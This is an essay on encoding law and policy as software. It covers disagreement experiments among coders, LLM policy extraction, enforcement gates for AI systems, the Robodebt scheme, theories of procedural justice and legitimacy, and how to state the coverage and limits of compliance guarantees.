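*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now question programmers' earlier view that turning law into code is largely literal translation. Experiments in which people separately encoded the same law support these doubts.

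Programmers can interpret even a speed limit differently when they turn it into code. American researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write programs that would issue tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. If a car does 62 miles an hour in a 60 zone for ten minutes, and the sensor takes a reading every second, a program might reasonably issue 600 tickets, one ticket for a continuous offence, or none because it allows a small margin. The results varied less, but still varied, in a group of programmers who received a specification that lawyers had reviewed.

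In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act. They began with four exceptions that let people use protected works for purposes such as study, criticism and parody. Each assistant wrote "atoms", basic statements that are either true or false, and combined them into if–then rules. To measure agreement between two assistants, the researchers divided the number of atoms the pair had in common by the average number the pair had written. Agreement averaged 4.27 per cent for atoms and zero for rules.

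At the start of the second week, the assistants met for two hours to agree on the main atoms, then separately encoded three other sections. Agreement on atoms rose to 57.64 per cent, but agreement on rules reached only 1.01 per cent.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement because the comparison was based on the text of the code, so two names for one idea counted as different atoms. After the researchers tidied up the names and structure, agreement on rules was 16.85 per cent in the first week and 38.72 per cent in the second. Some of the remaining differences were harmless. For example, one assistant wrote "other than a computer program" into a rule, while another wrote a general rule with an exception, and both versions were valid.

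Other differences could change results. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it into two, which would matter if a later rule applied only to research. Some differences came from competing readings of the Act, and tidying could not resolve those.

The experiment had only three participants and the sections changed each week, so it cannot show how far coders in general would agree. Agreement would not prove the coders right either, since three people who shared a misreading would score 100 per cent, and in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means.

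### Adding a lawyer to the team

People often suggest having lawyers work with the programmers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tried this with 19 computer scientists and six law students. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn a passage of American bankruptcy law into a program that identifies which debts bankruptcy will not cancel.

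The passage covers debts from fraud, child support and similar family payments, and student loans. Courts agree that each kind of debt needs its own answer. Only two of the 15 programs, one from each type of team, advised users correctly and completely on all three. Several teams believed that a fraudster could escape his debts by enrolling as a student. Other teams' programs stopped asking questions once a user said he owed child support, so they never told him that bankruptcy might cancel his student loans.

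Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that American courts interpret in two competing ways. None of the teams without a law student recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Six of them asked the user whether the phrase applied, two copied a definition from disability law, and one left it out and treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

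All six law students saw the problem, but five made the standard stricter so that the program could apply it. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which is harsher than the courts' approach. If the line for a family of four is $30,000, a family that earns $31,000 and has a child who needs expensive medicine fails the program's test, though a judge might well cancel the loan.

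Most of the mixed teams lost some of the law's meaning in passing it from the law student to the programmer. The law students wrote outlines and flowcharts that often didn't specify what should happen after each answer, so their partners guessed. In half of these teams, the law student didn't help test the program. In the mixed team that succeeded, the partners kept going back to the law and the code and explaining them to each other.

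One success in six against one in nine is too little evidence to conclude that lawyers make no difference. The participants were mostly students working to a short deadline, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience. The participants' failure to notice their errors is more worrying, because people who think their program is correct have little reason to ask for a review.

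### Translation by language model

Researchers now also use language models to turn written policies into formal rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that does this for rules about who may use which data. For each sentence of a written policy, the model fills in a fixed form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which data and under which condition. An ordinary program then turns the forms into a policy that a computer can enforce.

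To look for errors, the system rewrites each rule in English and asks a model whether the original sentence states it. Habib and colleagues tested the system on 714 sentences from four public datasets. They judged the translations themselves, without knowing which of several competing systems had produced each one, and found 95.7 per cent of this system's translations faithful. The automatic check sent 10.5 per cent of the sentences, or about 75, to a person for review, and these included 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewer corrected all 26, five wrong translations would remain. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 such sentences would have about 35 errors that the check had not sent for review.

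Checking only the form of the rules would be much worse. An earlier system from the same group tested whether a policy was well formed, for example whether any rule contradicted another. Its tests caught 9.2 per cent of the errors that the researchers planted in correct policies, such as a rule that opened a patient's whole record when the original sentence allowed access only to the medical identifier.

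Translation into the formal language can also lose meaning that the model extracted correctly. The language that Habib and colleagues use for the final policy can't express a condition such as "after registration closes". Their program keeps the conditions as comments, which the enforcing software ignores. A rule that lets doctors read the records of patients who consent would therefore let them read every patient's records. A stricter setting leaves out all conditional permissions, so doctors could not read even the records of patients who had consented.

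People can miss such errors even when they review every translation. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports four attempts to turn norms into code with a model from January 2024. In three of them, a person accepted wrong code as correct. One program was supposed to check the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, but it measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have put an object 400 kilometres up at zero distance from the ground beneath it. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, as the paper says, but these four attempts still illustrate how plausible a wrong translation can look.

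*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* distinguishes two criteria for a good translation. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the written policy appears in the formal one, and faithfulness means that every formal rule has a basis in the written policy. A translation can appear to meet both and still have no effect. If a rule applies to anyone with the role "manager", but the company's software records that role as "mgr", the rule matches nobody and raises no error. The paper looks for such faults by comparing the formal policy's verdicts with those of a model that reads the original text. This comparison would miss any misreading shared by the translation and the model.

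Many requirements have no clear test. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used models to extract rules from policy documents and mark which had an objective pass or fail. The model marked 86 per cent of 77 rules from the American health privacy regulation as testable, but only a third of 51 rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act. A company automating its compliance checks under the Act would have to leave the other two thirds to people or replace them with something measurable.

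The extraction was also incomplete. The system found 76 per cent of the passages that human annotators had marked as containing rules in the privacy regulation, but only 55 per cent in the AI Act. The contents of its rules were also not very similar to the human versions, with average scores between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores don't support the paper's claim that the rules "closely match" the human ones, although low similarity may partly reflect different ways of filling in the same form.

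### Separating the rule-writers from the engineers

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose taking the choice of rules away from engineers. For a self-driving car, transport specialists would write the rules in nearly ordinary language, and a public authority would approve and sign them. Engineers would build a general-purpose module that checks every command the AI sends to the steering, motor and brakes. If the AI commands a sharper turn than the rules allow at that speed, the module reduces the turn to the permitted maximum.

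Under this arrangement, the authority could change a limit without waiting for a software update, and the signature would show who had approved the change. But engineers build the module's interpreter, which translates the specialists' sentences into formal rules. One of the paper's examples of a clear rule is to slow down or brake when the car meets an obstacle. Somebody must decide whether a plastic bag is an obstacle and how much the car should slow down. If the specialists leave those decisions to the interpreter, the engineers are still making policy. The specialists could specify every threshold themselves, but then they would be doing the engineers' work, and Escher and colleagues' law students show how easily people leave gaps when they do that.

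The formal language also excludes probabilities. A specialist who wants the car to brake when a collision is likely has to replace "likely" with a fixed distance or speed.

Wang and colleagues tested the module with a language model navigating small maps. The model alone succeeded 90 per cent of the time on three-by-three maps and only 10 per cent of the time on seven-by-seven maps. With the module, which rejected moves onto impassable squares and made the model try again, it always succeeded. This shows that a gate can correct a poor planner when the rule is exact and the data are true. The map already marked which squares were passable, so the test did not involve translating a norm into a rule or dealing with a faulty sensor.

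The paper's security proof assumes that an adequate rule exists, under which every command that leaves the module is acceptable, and then treats that rule as the one in the signed file. But the authority might have signed a bad rule. Wang and colleagues say that they assume adequate rules and that the completeness of the rules is outside the paper's scope. Their design protects the rule-writers' choices from the AI, but the difficult task of making those choices well is left to the writers and the interpreter.

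Aegis, the gate that enforces a sealed policy, has the same limit. Mazzocchetti distinguishes the human-written norms from the machinery that enforces them, and does not claim to solve how to specify the policy. Yet he also says the proofs show that a system "could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to", which would follow only if the written policy captured all of ethics. Sealing the policy stops an administrator from quietly weakening it, but also makes errors in translating norms into rules slower to correct, because every amendment needs a quorum and a new seal.

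### Records that agree with each other

Even a rule that translates a norm perfectly can give the wrong answer if somebody feeds it false facts. David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, explained why in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that armies worried mainly about secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records.

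Part of their answer was to let staff change records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a clerk who takes £500 from the cash account must enter £500 in another account. The computer can confirm at any time that

opening balance + deposits − withdrawals = closing balance.

People still have to certify that the approved programs are right. The computer can then enforce the rule that nobody uses any others.

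Records can be consistent and still false. Suppose a clerk enters an order for 100 laptops, records their delivery, enters an invoice from a company he has invented and approves the payment. The records match and the accounts balance, but the storeroom is empty. The program can reject an impossible entry, such as a delivery dated 31 February, but it cannot detect a false entry that is plausible and matches the other records.

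Because computers usually cannot observe the storeroom, Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duty. One person orders the laptops, another records their arrival, a third enters the invoice and a fourth approves the payment, so the clerk now needs accomplices to commit fraud. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators cannot count on working together. The records then match the world as long as the people who observe it do not conspire or make the same mistake.

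### Checking records against the world

Salfeld-Nebgen cites Clark and Wilson's principle as a basis for the gate where separate services attest to tests, reviews and security scans. As with key holders, a second source adds little protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. A second team measuring the laboratory's model should therefore get its own copy of the public version and write its own requests, or it may repeat the first team's mistake with the safety filter.

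For facts that can change suddenly, such as whether a doctor is licensed, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking the source again immediately before the action. This protects against outdated information, but not against errors in the source.

An organisation can also investigate a random sample of its records. If 300 checks find no errors, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the records are false. In a system with 400,000 records, nearly 4,000 could still be false. The auditor also needs a reliable way to establish the truth in each sampled case, which may cost far more than the automatic decision did.

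Sometimes the best check is physical. An inspector can count the laptops in a storeroom, or an electronic sensor can report the temperature of a vaccine fridge. But the count only shows how many laptops were there that day, and a dishonest manager could borrow some from another branch for the inspection. Somebody could also move the sensor to a colder fridge, and its signed readings would then be accurate for that fridge but not for the one holding the vaccines.

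Other facts cannot be counted or measured. Under one test that American courts use for undue hardship, a borrower must have made "good faith efforts" to repay. Bank records can show that she paid nothing for two years, but someone has to judge whether she was evading the debt or had no money.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme translated the law into a rule incorrectly and applied that rule to invented income figures. Under the law, a person's unemployment or student benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid someone over a year or another long period. Between 2015 and 2019, the government spread these totals evenly across the fortnights and compared the averages with the incomes people had reported. If someone could not explain the difference, the system could treat the average as their actual income and calculate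 a debt from it.

An example with simplified benefit rates shows what could go wrong. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, and the tax office records it correctly. Spread over 26 fortnights, it comes to $1,000 each. At that income, her benefit would have been

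500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight.

The program concludes that she received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights and demands $5,850. She owes nothing.

The tax record in this example is true, the arithmetic is right, and the program treats everyone the same way. The government could have issued a zero-knowledge proof with every demand, and each proof would have passed. The error was replacing "income in the fortnight" with "average income", which is accurate for people with steady earnings but not for many people with casual or seasonal work. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen cases against payroll records would have exposed the error.

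Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payroll records. The automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. It left people to disprove the debt with payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

Better communication between lawyers and programmers would not have been enough to prevent this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. Escher and colleagues cite research concluding that the developers could have followed standards supplied by lawyers and officials, but put efficiency and savings first. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings but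 kept using averages in other people's cases.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, one of the people who had challenged the scheme. It stopped raising debts from averages alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

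A Federal Court judge approved a settlement with the scheme's victims in June 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it. Under the settlement, the government dropped the claims, refunded the money and paid $112 million in compensation, an average of less than $300 a person. The reported settlement value of more than $1.8 billion consists mostly of debts that people had never owed.

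The victims' lawyers challenged that settlement as inadequate because of the Royal Commission's evidence of what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

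## When following a procedure makes a decision right or legitimate

Proof that a procedure was followed sometimes also proves that the outcome was morally correct, but not always. Robodebt's program treated everyone alike and still demanded money that people did not owe. But if two friends toss a coin for a spare concert ticket, the winner's only claim to the ticket is that she won a fair toss, so proof that the toss was fair also proves that the result was fair.

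### A cake, a trial and a bet

To explain when following a procedure makes a decision right, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks in *A Theory of Justice* whether there is a standard for the right outcome that does not depend on the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

Suppose three people want equal shares of a cake. One cuts it and takes the last piece. If he cuts pieces of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, he will get the 25, so he does best to cut equal thirds. This is perfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard for the outcome and the procedure is sure to meet it. Proof that they followed the procedure also proves that the shares are equal, provided the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

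A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no procedure always achieves that. An honest witness may mistake one man for another, and a court that follows every rule may then convict an innocent man. A perfect record of the trial would show only that the court followed its rules.

Suppose two players start with £100 each and bet £10 at a time on a coin toss, and by midnight one has £160 and the other £40. This result is fair because it came from fair bets, which the players entered freely, with equal odds and no cheating. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, because no independent standard determines how much each player should have.

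The players must also actually have made the bets. If one had stolen £60 from the other's coat, they would have the same £160 and £40. Fair bets could produce almost any division of the money, so a division isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it. Someone who doubts the cake-cutter can weigh the slices, but the players' final sums don't show whether they gambled or one stole from the other. Only evidence about the procedure can show that the result is fair, so a trustworthy record matters more here than in the other two cases.

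Even then, the record may leave out why the players joined the game. A log of every toss would show nothing wrong even if the loser had joined only because the winner, his landlord, had threatened to evict him. Rawls applies the same condition to a whole economy, where a procedure for dividing income is fair only if the background institutions are just.

### Where a visa, a benefit and a model release belong

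The visa lottery is the case most like the bet. If every eligible applicant has an equal claim and a visa can't be divided, a fair draw makes the result fair among those who entered. A valid proof of the draw then shows that the result was fair among them, as well as that the draw complied with the rules, but it doesn't show that the law was right to exclude people born in certain countries.

A benefits decision is more like the trial. The law fixes what a claimant is due before the office decides, and the office may get it wrong. The risk of error depends on the benefit. If the state pays the same pension to everyone over 67 and has a reliable register of births, the procedure is nearly as reliable as the one for dividing the cake. It is much less reliable if an official has to judge whether the claimant could have found work. The office therefore needs to know how often its decisions are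 wrong as well as how often its staff follow the rules.

The laboratory's decision to release a model also resembles a trial, since a release can be a mistake even if the managers followed their procedure carefully. Courts sometimes learn of their mistakes when a DNA test clears a prisoner, but the laboratory is less likely to discover its own. It releases each model once, cannot observe what would have happened if it had waited, and may never learn that an attacker used the model. People also disagree about how much risk a model's benefits justify.

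Two officers' signatures and a score below 5 per cent would make the release right only if no fact about the model could make it wrong. In these conditions the managers may be tempted to treat the release as a bet and argue that following the procedure was enough. Following a procedure might be enough to make a smaller decision right. If 500 equally suitable hospitals want early access and the laboratory can support 50, a properly conducted draw makes the choice among them fair.

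### Why a mistaken verdict can still bind

If a procedure is imperfect, it is not obvious why anyone should respect a result she believes is wrong. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, begins with jury trials. A jailer who believes that a prisoner is innocent should not unlock the cell, and a neighbour who believes that an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him. Within limits, the verdict has this moral force even when it is mistaken. It would have little or none if the court chose verdicts at random. Estlund concludes that verdicts have this force partly because trials tend to reach the right answer.

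His account of democratic laws, epistemic proceduralism, is similar. A law gets its binding force from a fair procedure that does better than chance at finding good answers, so it can bind people who think it unjust. An extremely unjust law may still lack this force.

A fair procedure is not enough to make a law binding. Estlund points out in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that tossing a coin between two proposals is perfectly fair, yet few people would think they had to obey a law chosen that way. Holding a debate first would not help if only fairness counted, because choosing at random among the surviving proposals would be as fair as voting on them. He also rejects the view that a law binds only if it is correct, since nearly half the voters in a close vote might then conscientiously deny any duty to obey the result.

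Estlund argues that experts' knowledge does not give them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so he holds that a procedure has authority only if its justification is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. He does not count the objections of people who simply want to dominate others. Among the procedures that pass this test, he favours the one most likely to reach good decisions, even if a procedure that fails it would be more accurate.

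The hardest step is to explain why a procedure should bind people who never agreed to it. Estlund argues that if it would have been wrong to refuse consent to an authority, refusing does not free anyone from it. One objection is that a man who wrongly refuses to lend his car in an emergency has still not consented to its use. Estlund accepts that wrongful refusal does not always count as consent, but thinks that authority differs from invading someone's body or property. Critics can reasonably doubt that the difference is large enough, since authority usually comes with coercion.

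On this account, the laboratory's managers cannot rely on their expertise, though they may know more about the model than anyone else. They would need a procedure that visibly tends to catch dangerous models and that the people exposed to the risk could reasonably accept. A compliance guarantee would then be useful because it would show that the managers had followed that procedure for this release.

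### How much three votes improve one

A mathematical result from 1785 seems to explain how a group can tend towards right answers. The Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who choose between a right and a wrong alternative. Suppose three officers judge independently whether a model is safe to release, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

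*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the majority is more likely to be right than any single officer. If *p* is 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority is less likely to be right. The difference grows with the size of the group. A majority of 101 such officers would be right about 98 per cent of the time in the first case and 2 per cent in the second.

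A majority's accuracy grows more slowly with the number of voters when each voter is barely better than chance. If 1,000 voters each have a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority has about a 73 per cent chance, not the near certainty Estlund describes. It takes 10,000 voters to reach 98 per cent. His argument does not depend on the figure, because he rejects the theorem as a foundation for democracy. Many political choices have more than two options, and the best one may not reach the final vote. Voters who share a prejudice can also do worse than chance.

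The assumption that voters' errors are independent is also a problem. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, their errors will still coincide if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared assumptions about the economy and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

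Suppose that in half of all cases the officers simply adopt the conclusion of one test report, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Three officers are then right with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.648 = 0.624,

so half of the gain from voting is lost. With 101 officers the figure is about 79 per cent instead of 98, and no number of officers could raise it above 80. The laboratory would gain more from a second, separately designed test than from another hundred signatures.

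The size of the quorum matters too. If three independent officers each judge both safe and dangerous models correctly 60 per cent of the time, a 2-of-3 rule approves 35.2 per cent of dangerous models and 64.8 per cent of safe ones. A 3-of-3 rule approves only 6.4 per cent of dangerous models, but also only 21.6 per cent of safe ones. Which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to withhold a safe one, which the theorem doesn't determine.

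### Whether keeping to rules has moral worth

Estlund values procedures partly for their results. In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller (1969) argues that governing by rules has moral worth in itself. He imagines a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides cases without general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies new rules to past conduct, writes rules no one can understand, contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules constantly and lets officials ignore them. In Fuller's view, a ruler who avoids these failures treats people as responsible agents who can understand rules and plan their lives around them.

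Technical enforcement can prevent some of the failures of Lon Fuller's King Rex. A dated commitment to a rule stops a tax office from inventing one after the event, and a software gate can hold officials to the rule they announced. But an agency that proves it followed a secret law has still failed to publish that law, which is another of Rex's failures.

The philosopher Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which helps a murderer as much as a cook. McIlwaine quotes him in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law* as saying that a legal system based on racial segregation and religious persecution might in principle conform to the rule of law better than any Western democracy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly objected to Fuller that poisoning also has principles that make it effective, but nobody would call them a morality.

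Fuller and Raz disagree less than the knife analogy implies. Fuller accepted that his eight principles can serve many different aims. According to *Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, Raz later changed his view and argued that the rule of law is a virtue because it tends to make governments act with the manifest intention of serving the governed. Turner argues that even Raz's original account was not morally neutral, because it valued how the rule of law protects people's autonomy and dignity.

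Suppose a law bars a religious minority from university. If the government publishes the law and applies it consistently, a 16-year-old girl from that minority knows that she cannot study medicine at home, and she can save to study abroad. If officials act on whim, she might study for four years and then be expelled. Consistency helps her plan, but the law still wrongs her. Fuller is therefore right that compliance can have value even under a bad rule, and Raz is right that it does not make the rule good. Strict enforcement would also hurt her by preventing a sympathetic registrar from quietly letting her in.

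### What people need from those who govern by software

Raz and Fuller wrote about governments that announce laws and punish those who break them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Seth Lazar (2024) argues that the power of social networks, search engines, chatbots and other software that mediates between people is justified only if it serves a good purpose, follows a proper procedure and is held by someone with the right to use it.

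For example, Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Lazar finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he argues that it lacks the authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. He thinks the community subject to the power has to grant that authority through democratic procedures. The two officers at the laboratory would lack it too, since the managers appointed them.

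Lazar also explains why procedure matters apart from its results. If a company has power over its users but must keep to limits that they can enforce, the users have some power over the company as well. A proof of compliance can contribute to that power, provided the users can do something when a proof fails. He derives five requirements from the values behind legal procedure:

- authorship, meaning that people know the rules in advance and have a chance to influence them;
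- transparency about how the rules apply and who applies them;
- consistency;
- accountability for misconduct;
- resistibility, meaning a reasonable opportunity to resist when other limits on power fail.

Cryptographic proofs can establish consistency and support accountability. They do little for authorship, and nothing for resistance.

Lazar notes that the law's publicity, and the chance it gives people to resist, are almost accidental. Forcing everyone to obey is too expensive, so governments rely on people to follow the law voluntarily, which they can't do unless they know about it. Because they know the law and aren't forced to obey it, they can also criticise or disobey it. A filter that silently blocks messages works equally well if nobody knows the rule, so its designers have to publicise the rule deliberately.

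Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where software makes every forbidden act impossible, to show that the right to govern is more than a right to punish. Nobody can steal or hit a neighbour, so the city needs no police and its residents need no duty to obey. But somebody chose which acts to make impossible, and the residents can still ask what gave the designers that right.

Lazar describes an early list of principles that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The list did not rank the principles, so the model itself had to weigh them when they conflicted. When such a model refuses a request, the user cannot easily tell which principle it applied or hold it to account, as they might with a human official.

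Democratic authorisation may be too much to require of every service. A small chess website can ban insults without a vote because players who dislike the ban can go elsewhere. This justification is weaker for the dominant platforms, which Lazar expects people to keep using because they gain so much from them. It fails for the release of a dangerous model, since many of the people at risk never use it. They would have to rely on a legislature or regulator to act for them.

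### When people accept a decision against them

Psychologists have studied the separate question of whether people believe that an authority is legitimate. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago about the police, the courts and their own conduct, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate and to report obeying the law. Fair treatment mattered more to their views than whether they had got what they wanted. The study relied on self-reports from one city, so it is limited evidence that fair treatment causes obedience.

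In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and set them a target. Some students could comment before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

Later experiments examined automated decisions. Min Kyung Lee reported in 2018 that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and judging performance. In a 2020 study by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told that it was biased against certain groups. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in 2022 that people considered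 human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that people could interpret.

Much of this research relies on imagined cases in which participants have little to lose, and attitudes may have changed as AI has become familiar. The results still suggest that people are more willing to accept decisions, including those made by software, when they get a hearing and an explanation.

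However, people can accept a decision that isn't legitimate. A company could learn from the students who spoke too late that a comment box raises satisfaction even if nobody reads the comments. The study of biased algorithms suggests that people who benefit from a procedure may approve of it even when it wrongs others. Many victims of Robodebt paid without appealing, even though the government had no lawful basis for its demands. An authority can use surveys to find out that people distrust it, but not to establish that it has a right to decide.

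### Rules that nobody can break

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing systems so that people cannot break a rule. For example, a driver can ignore a 70 mph speed limit sign, but cannot exceed 70 in a car with that limit built in. The built-in limit saves lives if drivers would otherwise speed, but it also removes choices that turn out to matter.

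The clearest drawback of technical enforcement is that it can prevent justified exceptions. The law forbids people to damage a stranger's car, but a woman who breaks a window to save a baby from the heat has done the right thing, and a court can excuse her afterwards even if the legislature never foresaw her case. If a device made the window unbreakable without the owner's signature, the baby would die unless the designer had foreseen such an emergency.

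Disobedience can also change a bad rule. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year and ended after the US Supreme Court ruled against segregation on the city's buses. If automatic barriers had kept black passengers out of those seats, she could not have protested by sitting there. Brownsword notes that technological management removes the option of conscientious objection, or refusing to take part in something one thinks wrong. Lazar considers the loss of civil disobedience more important, because civil disobedience is public and invites others to join. He adds that someone can resist a particular rule without denying the ruler's right to govern.

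Brownsword has also worried about people's moral lives, because someone who cannot steal never gets to show that she would have been honest anyway. This loss seems real but small compared with the harm that some gates prevent. Few people would want their bank to leave its vault open to give customers that chance.

Whether a rule should be unbreakable depends largely on whom it binds. The freedom to break rules protects a bus passenger from her government, but a police chief with that freedom threatens everyone whose messages he can read. A technical control that denies him access without a judge's approval limits government power instead of adding to it. The case for unbreakable rules is therefore strongest when they bind officials and companies whose violations are hard to detect or undo.

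But a rule that appears to bind a powerful organisation may mainly bind its staff. If the laboratory's managers can rewrite the release rule and its engineers cannot, the gate gives the managers more control. An engineer who discovers that a model is dangerous might need to stop a release that has met every condition, and a well-designed gate would let her do so, at least until somebody outside management had heard her reasons.

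### Who may override the gate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, some philosophers think any official discretion is incompatible with the rule of law, while others think this depends on how the law frames and authorises the discretion. An override gives someone discretion to set aside a gate's refusal. For example, a doctor can make an exceptional request to open the file of another doctor's patient, and the hospital can record each such request for later review.

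Overrides also let mistakes through. Suppose a gate refuses 10,000 requests in a year, of which 100 deserved an exception. A supervisor recognises 90 of those, but also wrongly allows 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. If *G* is the average benefit of a deserved exception and *H* is the average harm of a mistaken one, the override does more good than harm only if

90*G* > 495*H*,

or *G* > 5.5*H*. A cabinet of painkillers could well meet this condition, because a patient in agony gains a great deal and staff can count the missing doses the next day. A server that holds a dangerous model's weights probably could not, since one mistaken release may be irreversible.

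An override for powerful people needs tighter limits. Police officers may have to read a kidnapper's messages before they can reach a judge. The software could give them access for 24 hours, notify a judge immediately, and delete the copies if she finds there was no emergency. The officers could then act in time but not hide what they did. The judge must be independent of them and have time to read their reasons. If officers used the override a hundred times a day, she would probably approve most requests unread.

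Sometimes the override should only allow people to stop an action. The laboratory could let any one officer halt a release but require several people to restart it. This suits decisions where waiting is usually safe, which is not the case when controlling a hospital pump.

### Appeals that can change the result

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the reviewer can consider facts that the program did not. A clerk who reran Robodebt's calculation on the same yearly income would get the same $5,850 debt. The woman needed a reviewer who would look at her payslips and could cancel the debt. She also needed the government to prove that she owed the money, rather than having to disprove the debt herself.

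Even an excellent appeals process misses most victims of a systematic error. If an office sends 1,000 wrong demands and 50 people appeal and win, the other 950 demands stand. That is how Robodebt's averaging stayed in use despite tribunal rulings against it. A better system would require the office either to stop using a method once a tribunal had rejected it or to challenge the ruling in a higher court, and also to reopen earlier cases. The office could use a tamper-evident log to find every decision made under the faulty version of the rule.

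When an action can't be reversed, people have to be able to appeal before it happens. The electricity company could warn customers two weeks before disconnecting them and keep the supply on while an appeal is pending. The laboratory could announce each release 30 days ahead and invite objections from outside researchers. It would also have to give someone other than the managers who approved the release the power to uphold an objection, because those managers would be reviewing their own decision.

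## How to describe these systems and how far to trust them

An outside researcher who wants to object to the laboratory's next release needs to know what its gating software checked. If the laboratory says only that the model is "cryptographically verified as safe", she can't tell whether the software checked signatures, a test score or both, or whether a manager could have switched it off.

A more useful announcement would specify the rule and its version, the actions it covers, who could break the guarantee, who can check it, what happens when something fails, and what the laboratory does not claim.

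### An airline's claim about its agent

In another invented case, an airline uses an AI agent to rebook passengers when it cancels their flights. The rule is that the new flight must leave within 24 hours of the original, in the same cabin and at no extra charge. A policy gate checks every change the agent makes in the airline's own booking system. In September the agent makes 10,000 changes. The gate checks 9,600 of them, and all 9,600 comply. The agent makes the other 400 in partner airlines' booking systems, which have no gate.

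Staff then pick 200 of the 9,600 at random and phone the passengers. They find six harmful changes. One left a 12-year-old who was travelling alone in an airport overnight. Another made a man miss his sister's funeral, although an earlier flight had a free seat. The airline now has three figures:

- compliance = 9,600/9,600 = 100 per cent of covered actions;
- coverage = 9,600/10,000 = 96 per cent of all actions;
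- estimated harm = 6/200 = 3 per cent of covered actions.

An advertisement for a "100 per cent compliant agent" would be true of the covered changes, but it would mislead most passengers. At the sample's rate of 3 per cent, 288 of the 9,600 changes would be harmful. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 per cent, or roughly 100 to 600 changes. Staff would have to make about 1,100 calls to estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

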